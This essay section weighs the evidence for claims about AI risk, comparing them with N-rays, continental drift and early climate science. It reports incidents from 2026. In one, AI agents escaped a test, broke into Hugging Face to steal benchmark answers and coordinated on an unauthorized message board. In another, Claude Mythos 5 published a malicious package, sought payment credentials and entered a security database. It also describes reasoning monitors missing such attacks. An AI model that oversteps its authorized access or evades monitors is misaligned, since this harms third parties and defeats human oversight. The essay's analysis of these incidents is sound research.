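Most intellectual work is harder to check than a proof, and much of it requires AI to be reliable as well as capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton and leading skeptics of AI catastrophe, have proposed measuring reliability and capability separately. They think reliability has lagged behind accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform a professional in the top 10% at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at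 a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100 and, if so, expected it by 2050.

That survey closed in May 2026, before the Millennium results, and one of its forecasts nearly came true while it was still open. It asked the experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

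Forecasting is another example. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier, professionals had led by 20 points.

We can be highly confident that people who expected AI to reach expert level unusually early were right about many kinds of intellectual work. The claim that it will do so in most intellectual work is probably right too, but how soon is much less certain.

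### Whether AI systems pursue unintended aims

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

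Anthropic has had similar trouble. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Each model was supposed to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, but it needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. That failed, but it found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

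This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody told the model to get money, but money was useful for its task. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the episode might have been a misunderstanding. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points in the record with edited evidence. If the mistaken belief had caused the behavior, stronger hints that the internet was real should have reduced it. They hardly did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Like Wood, who removed the prism in Nancy, Anthropic changed the supposed cause and checked whether the effect changed.

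The results are also more independent than those for N-rays. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) says Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI before it knew who or what was responsible. Its staff were therefore not seeing what a theory had led them to expect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

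But many of these cases come from similar tests. All four of Anthropic's came from hacking exercises built by one outside company, much as behaviorists in many laboratories gave their rats similar tasks. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious, although most of the models in those records probably had no chance to attack anyone.

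Skeptics focus more on the companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's title calls the Hugging Face attack a normal accident, a term for the failures that complicated systems are bound to produce. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks the attack's real lesson is that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. Companies can gain from making their products sound powerful, but worried researchers had also described this kind of accident, in which the product looks for its own way around an obstacle. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise suggests that even the theory's supporters did not know from it when to expect such behavior.

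In all of Anthropic's cases, the models were trying to finish their assigned task, though some also tried to abandon it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to hide evidence. The claim that trained systems sometimes use methods their makers would forbid is therefore very likely right. The stronger claim, that they will form lasting goals of their own and defend them, remains unresolved.

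### Whether developers can find and correct it

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior this serious. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The company at first gave too much weight to what the models wrote about their beliefs and later withdrew that interpretation.

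Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior, and that the filters on a model it sells would have blocked the three attacks it studied in detail. Training can also help. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. More training exercises aimed at good behavior reduced the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. But the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real attack. Anthropic also designed these checks after learning what had gone wrong, so they may be worse at catching new kinds of failure.

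Outside reviewers have found some of the companies' reassurances poorly supported. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into real systems during a test in January. The break-in was far from a catastrophe and does not refute METR's judgment, but it shows that a model can have no known incidents because nobody has looked in the right place.

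In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. The risk may still have been low.

AI companies themselves have provided good evidence that unintended behavior in current systems is hard to detect in advance. It is less clear whether this behavior will stay hard to correct. Training has reduced it, but Anthropic says that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

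### The case that the concern is insular

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They connect these movements to 20th-century eugenics, and argue that talk of AI utopia and extinction distracts from harm that AI already does to workers and minorities. If they are right about the history, people in these circles may agree because they share assumptions that few outsiders have examined.

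However, a belief's origin can't show whether it is true, and Hinton and Bengio came to the concern from ordinary machine learning. The criticism is stronger against agreement within the movements, which is weaker evidence if people learned the argument from the same few books. Field also found that the most worried respondents to his survey knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning, so unfamiliarity is not limited to skeptics.

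The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the arguments for an intelligence explosion are too weak to support such a dramatic conclusion. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. As a made-up example, suppose an AI first improves its own abilities by 10%, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Its abilities will level off about 21% above where they started. If every improvement is 10% instead, they will double about every seven rounds. The case for an explosion depends on which pattern is closer to the truth, and abstract argument cannot settle which one is.

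Thorstad's opponents can reply that AI could become dangerous through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion. Recent progress has been faster than most forecasters expected, but it has relied on rapidly growing spending, so it is only weak evidence that AI can keep improving itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, presenting their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They accept that a normal technology can transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarizes their view as placing AI in the same line of technologies as electricity and the car.

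One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but readers' wishful thinking is no more a refutation than the movements' history is. The Hugging Face attack is a better reply, because agents that organize a break-in on their own message board are hard to describe as ordinary tools. However, the attack is only weak evidence against the prediction that businesses will take a long time to adopt AI.

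The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity by 2040. They gave the same chance that it will matter more, as much as agriculture or even the rise of humans.

A year before that essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that numerical estimates of extinction risk make speculation look like measurement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no such record for human extinction caused by AI. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Bates, shows how much these estimates depend on method. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, while the contest he entered treated 7% to 35% as a reasonable range.

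Bates argues that averages mislead when several uncertain probabilities are multiplied. Suppose, again with invented figures, that disaster requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 50%. The combined risk is then 0.01%, 0.5%, 0.5% or 25%, each equally likely. It is 0.5% or less in three of the four cases, but the average is about 6.5%. Bates is right that the low cases are more common, but someone who doesn't know which case is real should still put the probability of disaster at about 6.5%, if the starting figures are right.

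Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest on that last condition, because nobody has a good way to choose the starting figures. But their criticism also counts against confident claims that the risk is tiny. They acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related complaint in a 2023 interview quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. He argued that researchers had tested models of climate change and COVID-19 against data, while two decades of serious discussion of AI risk had produced no model. Calculations like Bates's are models of a kind, but nobody can check their results against data, so they don't meet his standard.

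Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, arguing that it is a mistake to go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He is right, though this doesn't show that the danger is large. Another reply to Cowen is that the geologists who supported continental drift were right without an accepted mechanism, and LeCun was right without a proof that networks would train well. A missing model is still a reason for doubt, and in those cases the doubt lasted until someone found a decisive test.

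### The seven features, claim by claim

The table applies the diagnostic features to each claim, with the most informative ones first.

| Feature | Ability | Unintended aims | Hard to detect and correct | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication by outsiders | Strong in mathematics | Several companies and a government tester | A few reviews, mostly by safety groups | Impossible to do safely |
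| Dated predictions that rivals denied | Some failures, some striking successes | Few dates | Few dates | None yet testable |
| Answers to critics | Test results | Observed behavior | Partial | Arguments without a tested model |
| Local evidence that visitors can share | Unreleased models, some outside testing | One full record published | Limited access for investigators | None |
| Expert converts | Many | Hinton, Bengio | Hinton, Bengio | Hinton, Bengio, but not LeCun |
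| Dependence on funding or authority | Companies gain from optimism | Companies gain from both alarm and reassurance | Few funders and employers | Few funders |
| Falling concentration | Clear | Clear | Probably | Clear for low estimates, less so for high ones |

The evidence gets weaker as the claims move from unintended behavior to extinction. The main exception is the conversion of experts, since Hinton and Bengio came to worry about disaster as well as unintended behavior. But their expertise is in how neural networks learn, and whether misbehavior leads to extinction also depends on politics, security and how institutions respond.

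### Comparisons with the earlier schools

The claim about AI's abilities most resembles the deep learning school's, partly because AI companies have made the same bet as Hinton's group on a far larger scale. Because the same methods explain both successes, the claim about AI's abilities is less impressive as a separate success.

The claims about unintended aims and their correction are more like early climate science. Some of the best evidence comes from companies with a financial reason to hope the problem is small, as Exxon had. Anthropic is less reluctant to report such evidence than Exxon was, because it openly supports slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Climate scientists also had an equation linking carbon dioxide to heating, but nobody has one linking a model's abilities to how often it will misbehave, so today's failure rates are a poor guide to those of much stronger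 systems.

High estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe resemble the claims for N-rays in that they rely on trained judgment that no instrument can check. But nobody who worries about AI has refused a fair test, as Blondlot did, because no such test exists. The Italian geometers are a closer comparison, because the argument for catastrophe is also a long chain of informal steps, and many of the people who know it best learned it from one another. Like Severi's theorems, its conclusion might be true even if some steps are faulty, or it might fail in a case that nobody thought to examine.

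The claim that AI could cause human extinction differs from the earlier cases because, if it proved right, nobody would be left to record that. Physicists could look for N-rays and fail to find them without hurting anyone, and geologists lost little except time by waiting for evidence from the sea floor.

Years without a catastrophe don't provide much evidence against the claim either. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next 30 years, spread evenly, and another thinks it has none. The first thinks any one year has about a 99.6% chance of passing safely, and the second thinks it is certain to, so a safe year has a likelihood ratio of 0.996. Ten safe years would lower the ratio only to about 0.97. If most of the danger comes later, when AI is stronger, the early years provide even less evidence.

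Smaller failures are more useful as evidence. If stronger models kept behaving better in tests they could not recognize as tests, and outsiders confirmed it, that would be good evidence against the danger. Repeated attacks that got past each new safeguard would be evidence that the danger is real. The record so far is mixed, because there were serious incidents in 2026 but the newest Claude models have lower rates of misbehavior.

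The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore unresolved. Supporting claims about AI's abilities and misbehavior have passed tests outside the groups that first made them, which is strong enough evidence to reject the view that the worry is only a local habit like belief in N-rays. The evidence is too weak to show whether the risk is closer to 1% or 20%, so confidence in any particular figure should be low.
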